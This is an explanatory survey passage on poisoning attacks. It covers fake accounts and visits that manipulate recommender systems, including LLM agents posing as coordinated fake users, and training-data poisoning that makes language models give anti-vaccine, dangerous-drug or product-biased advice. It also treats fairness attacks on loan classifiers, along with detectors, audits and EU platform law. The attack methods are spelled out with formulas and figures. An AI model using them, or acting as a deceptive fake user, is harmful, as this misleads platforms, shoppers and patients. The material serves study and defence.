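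A contract can give the chain a simpler claim. If the shop had agreed to keep the chain's information confidential, the chain would not have to prove that its plans met the legal definition of a trade secret. If the shop had agreed not to train on the chats, it would have broken that promise before the attacker did anything. If it had promised only reasonable care, the dispute would again be about its precautions. Many commercial contracts also cap damages. The shop could sue the attacker for breaking its terms of use, provided it can identify him and he has the money to pay.

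## Fake users and fake visits in recommender systems

A recommender system learns from what its visitors do, so anyone who can open an account, or on some sites just load a page, can add records to its training data. A seller can do this to promote a product or hide a competitor's. Researchers call these attacks shilling, after the shill who poses as a satisfied customer.

### How a system learns that two items belong together

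Most recommenders use collaborative filtering, which predicts what one person will like from the behaviour of many others. If many people who watched one baking video also watched another, the system recommends the second to viewers of the first, without any information about what either video shows.

The simplest version counts joint visits. On YouTube, for example, a joint visit meant that somebody watched both videos in the same browser session. In *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems* (2017), Yang, Gong and Cai write the similarity of two items i and j as

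s = w_ij / f(w_i, w_j),

where w_ij is the number of joint visits, and w_i and w_j are the total visits to each item. Dividing by f stops the most popular items from appearing on every list. In the method that YouTube published, f is the product of the two totals. Amazon's published method amounts to using the square root of that product. The site then shows the most similar items under a heading such as "People who viewed this also viewed".

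Suppose an invented video site uses the product formula, and a seller of cake tins wants an advertisement on the top-ten list of a popular baking video. The baking video's own total is the same in every comparison, so the ranking depends only on each video's joint visits divided by its total visits:

| Video | Total visits | Joint visits with the baking video | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenth on the list | 2,000 | 200 | 10.0% |
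| Advertisement, before the attack | 450 | 0 | 0% |
| Advertisement, after the attack | 501 | 51 | 10.2% |

The seller needs m fake joint visits such that m / (450 + m) is more than 10%, so 51 are enough. The advertisement then replaces a video with 200 honest joint visits, because the formula favours items that few people have seen. This helps both good new videos and new advertisements find an audience. YouTube left out videos below a minimum number of views, but the 51 fake visits would also lift the advertisement over a minimum of 500. With the square root, which favours unpopular items less, the seller would need 106 fake visits.

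### A live test on five websites

An attacker with a limited supply of fake visits has to choose which lists to aim at. Yang and colleagues call the items that own these lists anchors. For each anchor j, the attacker works out the smallest sufficient number of fake visits, m_j, as in the example. They then choose the anchors that

maximise Σ a_j p_j, subject to Σ a_j m_j ≤ m.

Here a_j is 1 if the attacker targets anchor j and 0 if not, p_j is the probability that a random visit to the site goes to that anchor, and m is the number of fake visits available. The attacker estimates p_j from past visits. Suppose the attacker can make 250 fake visits. Targeting one anchor with 10,000 past visits would take all 250, while targeting two others, with 6,000 and 5,000 past visits, would take 120 and 130. The two smaller anchors are the better choice because together they reach more people.

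Demoting an item is harder than promoting one because an attacker can't delete real users' joint visits. Instead, they have to promote the items ranked below the target until it drops off the list. To remove the seventh item from a top-ten list, they must lift the items ranked eighth to eleventh above it.

Outsiders can't see joint-visit counts. YouTube displayed total views, but the other sites in the test showed only the recommendation lists, so the researchers estimated popularity from details such as the number of reviews. They corrected the estimates by watching how the lists changed after fake visits. In a simulation with 100,000 items, an attacker who could see only the lists achieved almost a third of the effect of one who knew every count.

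For each real site, the team chose 20 items to promote and 20 to demote. After about a week spent estimating the missing numbers, a single computer ran the attack for three weeks, opening the pages of targets and anchors one after the other. Every 12 hours the software checked the lists and replaced anchors where the attack kept failing. It also varied its timing and its apparent location to avoid the sites' filters. The promotion attacks had these results:

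| Site | List positions that counted | Fake joint visits per 12 hours | Average result per promoted item |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 9 | 2,400 | On the lists of more than 200 videos |
| eBay | 5 | 2,400 | On fewer lists than on YouTube, with a lower success rate |
| Amazon | 4 | 3,000 | Success on some slow-selling products |
| Yelp | 3 | 3,000 | On the lists of more than 20 restaurants |
| LinkedIn | not stated | not stated | On about 15 more people's lists |

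On YouTube, the attack succeeded on more than half of the chosen anchors, for both promotion and demotion. The anchors that carried a promoted video already had more than 600,000 views in total, but that isn't the number of people who saw the promoted video. The team didn't measure clicks or sales. The paper also doesn't describe any comparison items that the team didn't attack, so ordinary changes to the lists may explain some of the successes, especially in demotion, where an item only has to drop off the list.

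The Amazon result is also limited to recommendation lists based on views. Once a product had sold more than about five times in a certain period, Amazon replaced that list with one based on purchases. The team didn't attack purchase lists because that would have meant buying the products.

The sites had few defences. None asked suspicious visitors to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop automated visits. eBay gave much more weight to registered users, so the team registered ten accounts. In the simulation, showing popularity only in ranges of 2,000 visits cut the attack's effect by about 40%.

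The 2017 attack may well fail today, but no public test shows whether it does. By 2017, Google had already described a newer YouTube recommender based on deep learning, and Yang and colleagues didn't know whether their attack would work on it. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *IndirectAD* that many sites now limit how many accounts one device or internet address can register. However, platforms publish little about how well they catch fake visits, and none of the teams behind the later attacks described below reports trying them on a live site.

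### From counting visits to learning tastes

Many recommenders learn users' tastes instead of comparing counts. Their training data is a table with a row for each user and a column for each item, and most cells are empty because most users have tried only a few items. Matrix factorisation fills the gaps by giving each user and each item a short list of numbers. It predicts a user's interest in an item by multiplying the matching numbers in their two lists and adding the results.

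Suppose there are two numbers, which happen to correspond to crime fiction and cookery. A crime reader has (0.9, 0.1) and a cookbook has (0.1, 0.8), so the predicted interest is

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.17.

An attacker opens accounts that "read" a lot of crime fiction and also this cookbook. To fit these records, training might move the cookbook to (0.4, 0.8), which would raise the crime reader's predicted interest to 0.44 without any change to that reader's own record. Besides the target, each fake account needs other items, called fillers, to look like a real customer. Early attackers chose random items or bestsellers as fillers.

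Deep-learning recommenders replace the simple multiplication with a neural network but learn from the same table. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Huang, Mu and colleagues, 2021) was the first systematic study of how to poison them. The researchers added 5% fake users, roughly 300 accounts, to MovieLens-1M, a collection of film ratings from about 6,000 people. This got randomly chosen films recommended to 0.99% of the real users, or about 60 people, which was only about 1.2 times the result of the best earlier attack. The relative gain was larger for unpopular items. On a music dataset, the attack got them recommended to about 52.6 times more people than before.

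### Promoting one item through another

Researchers had generally found that an attacker needed fake accounts equal to at least 1% of a site's users. Mao and colleagues tried to attack with only 0.1% or even 0.05%. Their attack relies on some items being much easier to promote than others. For example, it would be hard to get a cookbook recommended to crime readers directly, but easy to get a certain thriller recommended to them. The attacker therefore promotes the thriller and gives the fake accounts purchase histories that include both books, so that the system associates the two.

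The thriller is a bridge item. Mao and colleagues call it a trigger item, by analogy with a backdoor, though the attacker doesn't have to place it in anybody's input later. To find it, the attacker trains a surrogate model on part of the site's data, tries briefly to promote each candidate, and keeps the one that responds best. They then adjust the fake accounts' histories to minimise

α × (loss for the target) + (1 − α) × (loss for the bridge item),

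where each loss is lower when the model recommends that item more. The main experiments gave the two equal weight, with α = 0.5. Trying all 20,679 books in one dataset as the bridge took about three and a half hours. Trying only the 500 most popular took eight minutes and kept 95.5% of the effect.

The measure of success is the hit ratio at 20:

HR@20 = (real users with the target among their top 20 recommendations) / (real users checked).

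The main test used Amazon book data from 21,965 people and a recommender called WRMF, a form of matrix factorisation designed for clicks and purchases. The comparison was an earlier attack that promotes the target directly:

| Poisoning rate (user accounts) | Fake accounts | Direct attack | IndirectAD, readers with similar tastes | IndirectAD, randomly chosen readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 0% | 1.1429% | 0.4019% |
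| 0.05% | 5 | 0% | 0.3810% | 0.0117% |

The score was also zero without any attack. The four decimal places suggest more precision than the test had. The main results for readers with similar tastes are all multiples of 1/1,050, so 1.1429% probably means 12 recommendation lists out of 1,050, and 0.3810% only four.

The direct attack's zero scores are also unreliable. In further runs with randomly chosen readers, the direct attack scored 0.1530% at the 0.05% poisoning rate and IndirectAD scored 0.1857%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. At the 0.1% rate, IndirectAD was clearly ahead, scoring 0.7375% against 0.3059%. The bridge item therefore seems to help, but the evidence is weak at the lowest poisoning rate.

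The attack also worked on two neural-network recommenders, although the attacker had prepared it on WRMF. At the 0.1% rate, both recommended the target to 0.76% of the readers with similar tastes. The attack added little when the target was already recommended often. In the MovieLens data, 5% to 7% of users were getting the target film without the attack, and IndirectAD raised this by at most 1.2 percentage points.

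On a site with a million users, a poisoning rate of 0.05% means 500 fake accounts, compared with 10,000 at 1%. A determined seller might well create 500. But if the scores in the table held at that scale, those accounts would get a book onto the lists of about 381 people in a group of 100,000 with similar tastes, which is fewer people than fake accounts. An experiment with five fake accounts can't establish whether the scores would hold, or whether the number of fake accounts an attacker needs grows in proportion to the number of users.

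### Fake users run by AI agents

Mass-produced fake accounts tend to resemble one another, but language models can make them more varied. *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced Agent4SR, the first attack to use language-model agents as the fake users. Given a target product, the model invents a person who would want it, including their age, job and interests. A second query checks that this person would choose the product. The model then picks a varied set from many such characters, and each one rates and reviews other products to fit its profile, with a memory of its earlier opinions.

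The agents also mention the target's features in reviews of unrelated products. If the target is a large curved monitor, an agent might write in a desk review that the desk suits a large curved screen. A recommender that uses review text may then link the desk to the monitor. Earlier attacks that generated convincing profiles needed real users' histories, which sites usually keep private, while Agent4SR needs little more than public product information. Gu and colleagues report that it was more effective than other attacks that use so little information.

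*Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the text of fake reviews. Its attack, RAGAN, gives a language model real reviews of similar-looking products as examples and prompts it to write a new one in the voice of a particular kind of customer. With fake accounts equal to 3% of users, RAGAN put the target product in the WRMF recommender's top ten for 63% of real users.

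That figure comes from a dataset of musical instruments with only 1,429 users, so 3% is about 43 accounts. Even fake accounts with randomly chosen fillers reached 26% there. WRMF doesn't use reviews, so the generated text can have helped only indirectly, through the surrogate model that guided the choice of ratings. A recommender that uses reviews is a fairer test of the text. On one of these, RAGAN reached 33% with a poisoning rate of 0.5%, or about seven accounts, compared with 12% for an earlier attack with clumsier reviews.

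In both attacks, the fake users act independently once the attacker has created them. *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) puts a group of fake users under one coordinator, itself a language model. In each of up to 18 rounds, the coordinator gives every fake user a role. Some test what the site accepts, some build up an ordinary-looking history, some promote the target, and the rest do nothing. The coordinator tracks the target's rank in the recommendations its own accounts receive, and slows the campaign if the site seems to be discarding their ratings.

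The team tested this system, AGAS, on public datasets. On a small set of film ratings, it put an unpopular film in the top ten for 4.0% of real users of a matrix factorisation recommender. The best earlier attack reached 1.4%, and without an attack the figure was 0.2%. On Amazon data, AGAS reached 1.6%. Preparing a campaign took about 24 minutes, while attacks that first train a profile generator took hours.

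### How well detectors find the fakes

The oldest detectors examine each account separately, looking for signs such as ratings far from the average. Later ones also look for groups of accounts that choose the same items. In 2021, Huang and colleagues tested a detector that used statistics of each account's ratings. It worked well on older attacks but missed about 30% of the fake users that their own attack created.

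Many claims that an attack is hard to detect are based on tests against Fraudulent Action Propagation, a 2015 detector that spreads suspicion from a few accounts to others through the items they share. *AlignPoison* (2026) used it to test an attack on generative recommenders, which produce an item's identifier piece by piece, as a language model produces text. When set to flag 1% of honest users, the detector caught between 0.0% and 1.2% of the fake ones, about as many as picking accounts at random would have caught.

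Mao and colleagues ran the same detector on IndirectAD and measured its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen fake account looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5, but the detector scored at most 0.22, which means it usually rated the fakes as less suspicious than real users. Reversing its ranking would have given an AUC of at least 0.78, but an operator who didn't know about the attack would have no reason to reverse it.

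A simple check for unusual pairs of items did better, with an AUC of 0.72 at the 0.1% poisoning rate. The attacker could weaken the check by putting both the target and the bridge item in only 30% of the fake accounts. This lowered the AUC to 0.61, but it also lowered the hit ratio from 0.74% to 0.40%.

Nguyen and colleagues tested five detectors against AGAS on five datasets. The detectors caught 26% to 35% of its fake users, compared with 75% to 91% for AgentSA, an attack by Gu and colleagues that gives each fake account its own agent. However, the test conditions were far from realistic. In one case the detector classified only 38.5% of accounts correctly. Together with its other published scores, this implies that about half the accounts in the test were fake and that the detector flagged more than half of the honest ones. A working site is unlikely to have that many fake accounts, and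 no operator would use a detector that flags so many honest users.

Defenders are more likely to catch fake users if they combine several kinds of evidence. *TH-GNN* (Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur, 2026) describes a detector that uses the items an account shares with others, the content of its reviews and the times it was active. Fluent reviews can fool a text-only filter, and a plausible choice of items can fool a filter based only on links between accounts, but a group of agents may still be detectable because they act in a burst. On Agent4SR's fake users, the combined detector had an average F1 score of 0.825, compared with 0.716 for the best text-only detector. Its false alarm rate was below 4.5%, compared with 6.8% to 12.5% for the other detectors.

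The tests covered five kinds of attack but not AGAS, which appeared a month later and is designed to avoid synchronised activity. A simulation also can't show how real attackers time their campaigns, because the researchers choose when the fake users act.

Some fakes may be impossible to recognise from their behaviour, because an attacker can copy a real person's history and add the target item. *Auditing Representation-Space Fraud Detection* (2026) treats copied profiles as a known limit of detection, and its own tests confirmed this. Personal details are also a limited safeguard. Wang and Du (2025), in *Shilling Recommender Systems by Generating Side-feature-aware Fake User Profiles*, point out that fakes without an age or occupation stand out on systems that use such data, so their attack takes these details from real users and generates ratings to match.

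### What the benchmarks leave out

Nearly all of this evidence comes from public datasets, where adding a fake user means adding a row to a table. On a real site, the attacker has to register the account, get past software that detects automated behaviour, and keep the account active believably. Mao and colleagues list these obstacles and say they tested none of them. A platform can also see devices, internet addresses and payments, which the datasets don't include. An account with a perfectly copied history would still look suspicious if it shared a device with 50 others.

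Purchases are another obstacle. Several of the datasets record reviews or purchases, and an attacker might have to pay for every filler item to make fake accounts count as buyers. With 500 accounts each making ten €10 purchases, the attack would cost €50,000 before any refunds, which is a lot for a place on a few hundred lists. Fake views are far cheaper, but a site can give them less weight, as eBay's preference for registered users shows.

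Time matters most for attacks that depend on feedback. In the 2017 test, the lists took 24 to 48 hours to reflect fake visits. If a site updated at that speed, an 18-round AGAS campaign that waited for each result would take 18 to 36 days instead of 24 minutes. The platform could study the accounts throughout that time.

Platforms have difficulties of their own that the benchmarks hide. With five fake accounts for every 1,000 real ones, a detector that wrongly flagged 4.5% of real users would accuse 45 honest people to catch at most five fakes. Deleting all those accounts would annoy more customers than the attack did. A platform could instead give suspicious accounts less influence on the recommendations, a remedy that Yang and colleagues suggested for visits when a detector isn't very accurate. An honest customer whose clicks counted for less would probably never notice. (A later section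 covers the law on fake reviews and the proceedings against TikTok.)

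## Language models trained to give biased or harmful advice

A poisoned language model can generate arguments for a product when a user asks what to buy, rather than just listing it as a poisoned recommender system might. It can also generate arguments for a political claim or a dangerous treatment. The attacker plants training text that repeats a preference or a falsehood. This kind of poisoning needs no trigger, so the model may present that preference or falsehood as advice to anyone who asks about the subject.

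### How repetition changes an answer

A language model's answer to a factual question depends partly on how often each version of the fact appears in its training data. Suppose a share q of the statements about some fact are false, and the model gives the false version a probability of r. Its average loss on those statements is

−(1 − q) × log(1 − r) − q × log r,

which is lowest when r = q. If 10% of the statements are false, a model that fits them perfectly will give the false version 10% of the time.

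The effect therefore depends on the poison's share of the text on that subject, which can be far larger than its share of the whole collection. If 10 million tokens in a collection of 100 billion discuss the safety of one vaccine, another million tokens of falsehoods would make up about 9% of the text on that vaccine but only 0.001% of the collection. Unlike a backdoor, this kind of poison competes directly with true statements, so the finding that a roughly fixed number of poison samples is enough may not apply.

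In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) varied the share of false statements in the training text. They continued pre-training models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on text about 52 items of general knowledge, such as the year the First World War ended. When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. This rose to 27% to 33% when half were false, and to above 55% when 90% or more were. The share of answers that matched neither version stayed fairly steady, so the models were mostly switching from the true answer to the false one rather than becoming vague. The training text covered only these items, so the experiment can't show how quickly the same change would happen in text that also covered other subjects.

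### Vaccine misinformation for five dollars

Alber and colleagues at New York University tested the attack on medical advice in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, January 2025). They replaced a small part of The Pile, a popular public training collection that includes medical papers, with false medical articles written by a language model. They then trained models on the altered collection, and clinical reviewers judged how harmful the models' answers were without knowing which model had written them.

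Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation* quotes the main result, that replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation led to a "4.8 percent increase in harmful content". The quotation doesn't include a starting rate or specify whether the increase is relative or in percentage points. If a clean model gave harmful answers to 20% of the prompts, the poisoned one would give them to about 21% if the increase is relative, or 24.8% if it is in percentage points. The prompts were also adversarial, according to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, so ordinary patients' questions might produce less harm. An increase of this size doesn't justify calling the whole model "compromised", as Tangermann's headline does.

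The million tokens made up 2,000 articles, or about 1,500 pages, and cost $5 to generate. At that price, the 200,000 articles needed to reach the same share of a 10-trillion-token collection would cost $500. Neither figure includes getting the articles into a developer's collection. NYU Langone, the authors' hospital, says an attacker could do this by hiding fake articles in a website's code, where visitors can't see them but a crawler may collect them.

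The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on the public benchmarks that developers commonly use to evaluate medical models. These benchmarks cover many topics, so wrong answers on one narrow topic barely change the total score. If five questions in a test of 1,000 concerned vaccines and the poison made the model get all five wrong, its score would fall by half a percentage point. That is well within the test's margin of error, which is more than two points for a model that scores about 80%.

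### Poisoned fine-tuning for medical advice

An attacker who can poison fine-tuning data can change medical advice much more. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, gave models real patients' notes and asked for recommendations on vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests. They fine-tuned some models on sound answers and others on answers that discouraged vaccination, combined dangerous drugs or ordered unnecessary tests. They also tried leaving a model's parameters alone and simply adding malicious instructions to the prompt. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, these were the shares of patients who got each recommendation:

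| Recommendation | Clean fine-tuning | Poisoned fine-tuning | Malicious instructions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | 99.5% | 20.4% | 6.5% |
| Dangerous drug combination | 0.5% | 60.2% | 61.2% |
| Ultrasound | 49.5% | 97.0% | 93.5% |
| MRI scan | 45.5% | 97.0% | 93.5% |

The last column shows that an attacker can cause similarly bad advice without corrupting an assistant's training, by planting instructions in its stored memory. Bad advice alone therefore doesn't prove that the training was poisoned.

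The fine-tuning attack needs a lot of poisoned data. Harmful recommendations became more common as the poisoned share of the fine-tuning data grew, and for CT scans and X-rays the effect levelled off only when that share reached around 75%. An outsider who contributes a few records couldn't poison that much data, but a dishonest data supplier or employee might.

Some differences between the poisoned and clean models' scores on three medical exams were too large to be chance, although Yang and colleagues describe the scores as similar. The model poisoned against vaccines scored 69.9% on one exam, compared with 73.6% for its clean counterpart, and the model poisoned to combine dangerous drugs scored 61.2% on another, compared with 67.7%. Each gap is more than three times its standard error. The model poisoned to order unnecessary tests scored slightly higher than its clean counterpart on all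 three exams. A developer without a clean model for comparison would have had no reason to suspect any of these scores.

### Screening answers with a knowledge graph

Because benchmarks didn't detect their poisoned models, Alber and colleagues proposed checking each answer before a user sees it. Their method uses a biomedical knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between concepts, such as a drug and a disease it treats. Software compares the medical claims in an answer with these links and flags any that the graph doesn't support. The check doesn't depend on which model produced the answer, and according to NYU Langone it runs in near real time on consumer-grade hardware.

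In a simulation, the method had a recall of 91.9%, so it missed about one in twelve of the poisoned models' harmful outputs. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports an F1 score of 85.7%, which, with that recall, implies that roughly a fifth of the method's flags were false alarms. That share would be higher in a clinic where harmful answers were rarer than in the test.

A graph can only help with claims that somebody has entered in it, so a new treatment might trigger a false alarm until the maintainers add it. Omissions are a more serious gap. If a model never mentions a vaccine to a patient who needs one, the software has no false claim to find. Most of the damage in the vaccine row of the table above could come from such omissions.

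### Making a model prefer one product

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) was the first study to test whether planted preferences survive a chatbot's full training. It is now mainly of historical interest, because the models were small and weak even for the time. The team trained models of 0.6 to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, about 5% of what the original 7-billion-parameter model was trained on. They poisoned 0.1% of the tokens.

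For the attack on preferences, the researchers chose 50 pairs of competing products, such as HP and Epson printers, and 50 factual comparisons, such as whether Mont Blanc or Mount Everest is taller. They wrote 50 questions about each pair. They turned 40 of these into poison, short chats in which the assistant always favoured the attacker's choice, and kept the other ten for testing. A test counted as a success if the model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the attacker's choice than to the opposite sentence.

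The team then fine-tuned the models on examples of helpful and safe answers, and trained them further on human preferences between answers. After both stages, the models still favoured the attacker's products and false facts more often than clean models did. A separate backdoor meant to unlock harmful answers had no measurable effect on safety after the same training. This may be because safety training directly opposed that backdoor, while nothing in the later training concerned products such as printers.

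The amount of repetition makes the result less alarming. Forty chats for each of 100 pairs made 4,000, most of them only a few dozen tokens long. Filling 0.1% of 100 billion tokens with them would require repeating each chat hundreds of times or more. The test questions also covered the same pairs as the poison, and the team compared the probabilities of prewritten sentences instead of counting what the models recommended in conversation. In the later experiment by Graf and colleagues, ordinary instruction fine-tuning removed most of a planted preference for one company, so persistence seems to depend heavily on how the attacker writes the poison and how the developer trains the model afterwards.

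Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, needed far less poisoned data because they added it during fine-tuning. They tried to make a model insert advertisements for an invented shop into its summaries of product reviews. After they added 25 poisoned summaries to 10,000 fine-tuning records, the 9-billion-parameter model advertised the shop in 69.4% of its review summaries and never in other tasks. So few were needed partly because the clean records came from other tasks, so there were apparently no clean review summaries to counteract the 25 poisoned ones.

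The team then used the poisoned model as a teacher, training a student model with 2 billion parameters on its answers. The student advertised the shop in 76.9% of its summaries. In a second version of the experiment, the teacher's training data included 50 poison samples covering a variety of tasks. On tasks that neither model had trained on, the teacher advertised the shop in 5.6% of answers and the student in 33.4%. A likely reason is that the student's training data contained many more poisoned examples. The teacher advertised the shop in 69.2% of its answers on the student's training tasks, and at that rate about 3,500 of the student's 5,000 training records would have contained the advertisement, compared with 50 in the teacher's data.

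Both models scored about as well as clean models on a general-knowledge test. Filters for unnatural text, bias detectors and language models acting as judges failed to stop the attack. The researchers had revised each poisoned answer until another language model rated it as barely biased, so it isn't surprising that similar judges missed the bias. A company that buys fine-tuning data could look for a simpler sign, such as a brand name that keeps appearing in answers to people who never mentioned it.

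### When the right answer hides a wrong decision

An auditor who suspects a particular falsehood can ask the model about it directly. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, tested how much an auditor can learn this way. They trained eight models on statements naming the wrong capitals for some countries. They then asked each model yes-or-no questions about whether a country's capital was in a given group of cities, and applied a fixed rule to the answers to pick one of eight cities.

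When asked directly, the poisoned models preferred the false capital at least 95.8% of the time. In the game, the false capital was picked only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often after training on false statements than after training on true ones. Total errors rose more, by 3.3 to 26.4 points, because a mixture of right and wrong answers often made the rule produce a third city. Direct questions can therefore exaggerate the practical damage.

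It can also miss damage. After a smaller amount of poisoning, one model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. But those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the choice changed from the true capital to the false one. The model's preference for the true capital had become so slight that the longer chain of questions reversed it.

Teaching the model the truth again didn't always repair its decisions. In one version of the experiment, false statements had replaced the true ones. After corrective training, these models preferred the right capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons but won only 10.8% of games, slightly worse than choosing at random. Clean models given the same extra training won 88.4%. When the false statements had been added alongside the true ones, the corrected models still won 82.7%. The first result is a reason for caution about relying on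 direct questions, but it comes from one small model and three runs, so it doesn't show how well correction usually works.

The same study used real misinformation from Australia's bushfires of 2019–20. Police in New South Wales had taken legal action against 183 people, only 24 of whom faced charges over deliberately lit fires, but Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on the posts and asked them for summaries and briefings about the fires. The models mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with three after training on corrected posts and one after training on neutral text. Only seven of the 15 answers gave the number 183, so a search for that number would have missed the other eight.

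### Poisoning a lender's records against one group

An attacker who supplies training data can also teach a classifier that approves loans or job applications to disadvantage people. Research on such attacks began in earnest in 2020. *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) showed that poisoned data prepared on a surrogate model could widen the gap in how a classifier treated different groups, even when the attacker couldn't inspect that classifier. *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (2020) described an attack that strengthened the link between a person's group and how far the classifier placed them from the line between acceptance and rejection.

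Chan and Tong (2025), in *Adversarial Bias*, use two measures of unfairness. Statistical parity difference is the gap between two groups' approval rates:

SPD = |P(approved | group A) − P(approved | group B)|.

Equalised odds difference (EOD) compares people from different groups who have the same true outcome. For a lender, it is the larger of the gap in approval rates among people who would repay and the gap among people who would default. Both measures run from 0 to 1.

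An attacker who wants a model to favor group A over group B trains a surrogate model and looks for members of group A it rejects and members of group B it accepts. The attacker copies some of these people's records, labels the copies from group A as good cases and those from group B as bad ones, and adds them to the data. They then retrain the surrogate and repeat the process. Finally, they choose the set of poison samples that most reduces fairness with the least loss of accuracy.

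An invented lender has 200 past loans:

| Group | Repaid, steady income | Repaid, irregular income | Defaulted, steady income | Defaulted, irregular income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 42 | 18 | 12 | 28 |
| B | 28 | 12 | 18 | 42 |

The lender uses naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats each fact about an applicant as separate evidence. With equal numbers of repaid and defaulted loans, it approves an applicant if this product is above 1:

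(repaid loans in the applicant's group / defaulted loans in the group) × (repaid loans with the applicant's income type / defaulted loans with that income type).

For an applicant from group B with a steady income, the product is 40/60 × 70/30 ≈ 1.56, so the lender approves the loan. It approves everybody with a steady income and nobody else.

An attacker now adds 22 records. Eleven show members of group B with steady incomes who defaulted, and eleven show members of group A with irregular incomes who repaid. For the same applicant, the product falls to 40/71 × 70/41 ≈ 0.96, and the lender rejects the loan. For members of group A with irregular incomes, it rises from 0.64 to 1.04. Measured on the original 200 people, the results are:

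| | Original records | With 22 poison samples |
|---|---|---|
| Group A approved | 54% | 100% |
| Group B approved | 46% | 0% |
| Statistical parity difference | 0.08 | 1 |
| Equalised odds difference | 0 | 1 |
| All applicants approved | 50% | 50% |
| Accuracy | 70% | 60% |

The lender would see the same overall approval rate. It might notice the fall in accuracy, but real classifiers use many more facts about each applicant, which makes an attack easier to hide. On benchmark datasets, Chan and Tong report much greater unfairness than earlier attacks caused, often with a similar or only slightly larger loss of accuracy.

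Their attacker can read the lender's training data, which few outsiders could do, and their classifier takes the applicant's group as an input. Leaving the group out would block the attack in its simplest form, though a postcode or a first name can stand in for it. (The next section covers discrimination law.)

### Finding out where a bias came from

The original records in the example already produced a gap of 0.08, because members of group A had repaid more often. The attacker added the other 0.92. Chan and Tong also define the harm by comparing the poisoned classifier with one trained only on clean data.

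An auditor can make this comparison by retraining the model without the records from one supplier or period. If the gap almost disappears, those records caused it. Retraining a lending model takes minutes, so the auditor can repeat the test for every source. They can also check suspicious records against outside evidence such as bank statements, which the 22 invented borrowers would not have. If the records are genuine and the gap remains whichever source is left out, the bias was probably already in the lender's history.

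An auditor has to compare models with equal amounts of training, because further training can itself change a model. When Tian and Rizoiu trained a 9-billion-parameter model on false statements about capitals, its score on a general-knowledge test fell by 4.39 percentage points. But it scored only 0.31 points below a copy trained on true statements in the same positions, a difference small enough to be chance. An auditor who compared it only with the original model would have blamed the false statements for a loss that came almost entirely from the extra training. Clean models also differ somewhat from each other, so the auditor needs several clean models and several poisoned ones.

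Retraining identifies the records responsible, but not why someone supplied them. A careless clerk could have entered the same 22 loans. Evidence of an attack would have to come from elsewhere, such as a group of new accounts that submitted matching records on the same day.

State media are harder to classify as poison. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that governments can influence models through their control of the press. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) describes an experiment in which further pre-training on Chinese state-coordinated media made models more favourable to the Chinese government. Removing those articles would presumably reduce the bias, just as removing the 22 loans would. But a government that publishes propaganda for its own citizens hasn't necessarily tried to corrupt a model, and without that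 aim the articles are biased data rather than poison.

Commercial language models are also much harder to audit than a lender's classifier, because outsiders can't see the training data and nobody retrains such a model to test the effect of one source. Waight and colleagues therefore combined experiments on open models with audits of commercial ones and a comparison across countries. In the comparison, models gave answers more favourable to those in power when prompted in the languages of countries with less media freedom. The researchers acknowledge in Good Authority that none of their six studies could prove the cause alone, and they rely on the combined evidence.

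## Legal exposure for manipulated recommendations

Suppose a marketing agency uses fake accounts to get a seller's cake tins onto a shopping site's recommendation lists. The law treats the agency that planted the false records, the seller who profits from them, and the site that was deceived differently. A regulator will usually find the site first, because it has an address and money, while the agency may be anonymous and the seller may deny having hired it.

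### What the EU requires of large platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, puts its duties on the site. The text in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* requires platforms that use recommender systems to explain in their terms the main criteria that determine what people see. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling, once the European Commission has designated them. This gives little protection against fake accounts, because a plain list of the most-viewed videos uses no profiling and fake views still move a video up the list.

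Articles 34 and 35 are more relevant to manipulated recommendations. They require a designated platform to assess, at least once a year, the risks its service creates, including risks to elections. The assessment must consider "intentional manipulation of their service", including fake use and automated exploitation. The platform must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks, such as testing and adapting its recommender.

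The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for an intentional or negligent infringement. A platform breaks these rules if it failed to look for the risk of manipulation or did too little about it. The fact that someone manipulated its recommendations isn't enough by itself, just as a data breach doesn't by itself prove inadequate security under the GDPR.

### TikTok and Romania's annulled election

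On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a little-known nationalist, won the first round of Romania's presidential election. Romanian intelligence reports described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active in supporting him in the two weeks before the vote. The Constitutional Court annulled the election after receiving what Euronews (2024) called evidence of Russian interference, particularly on TikTok.

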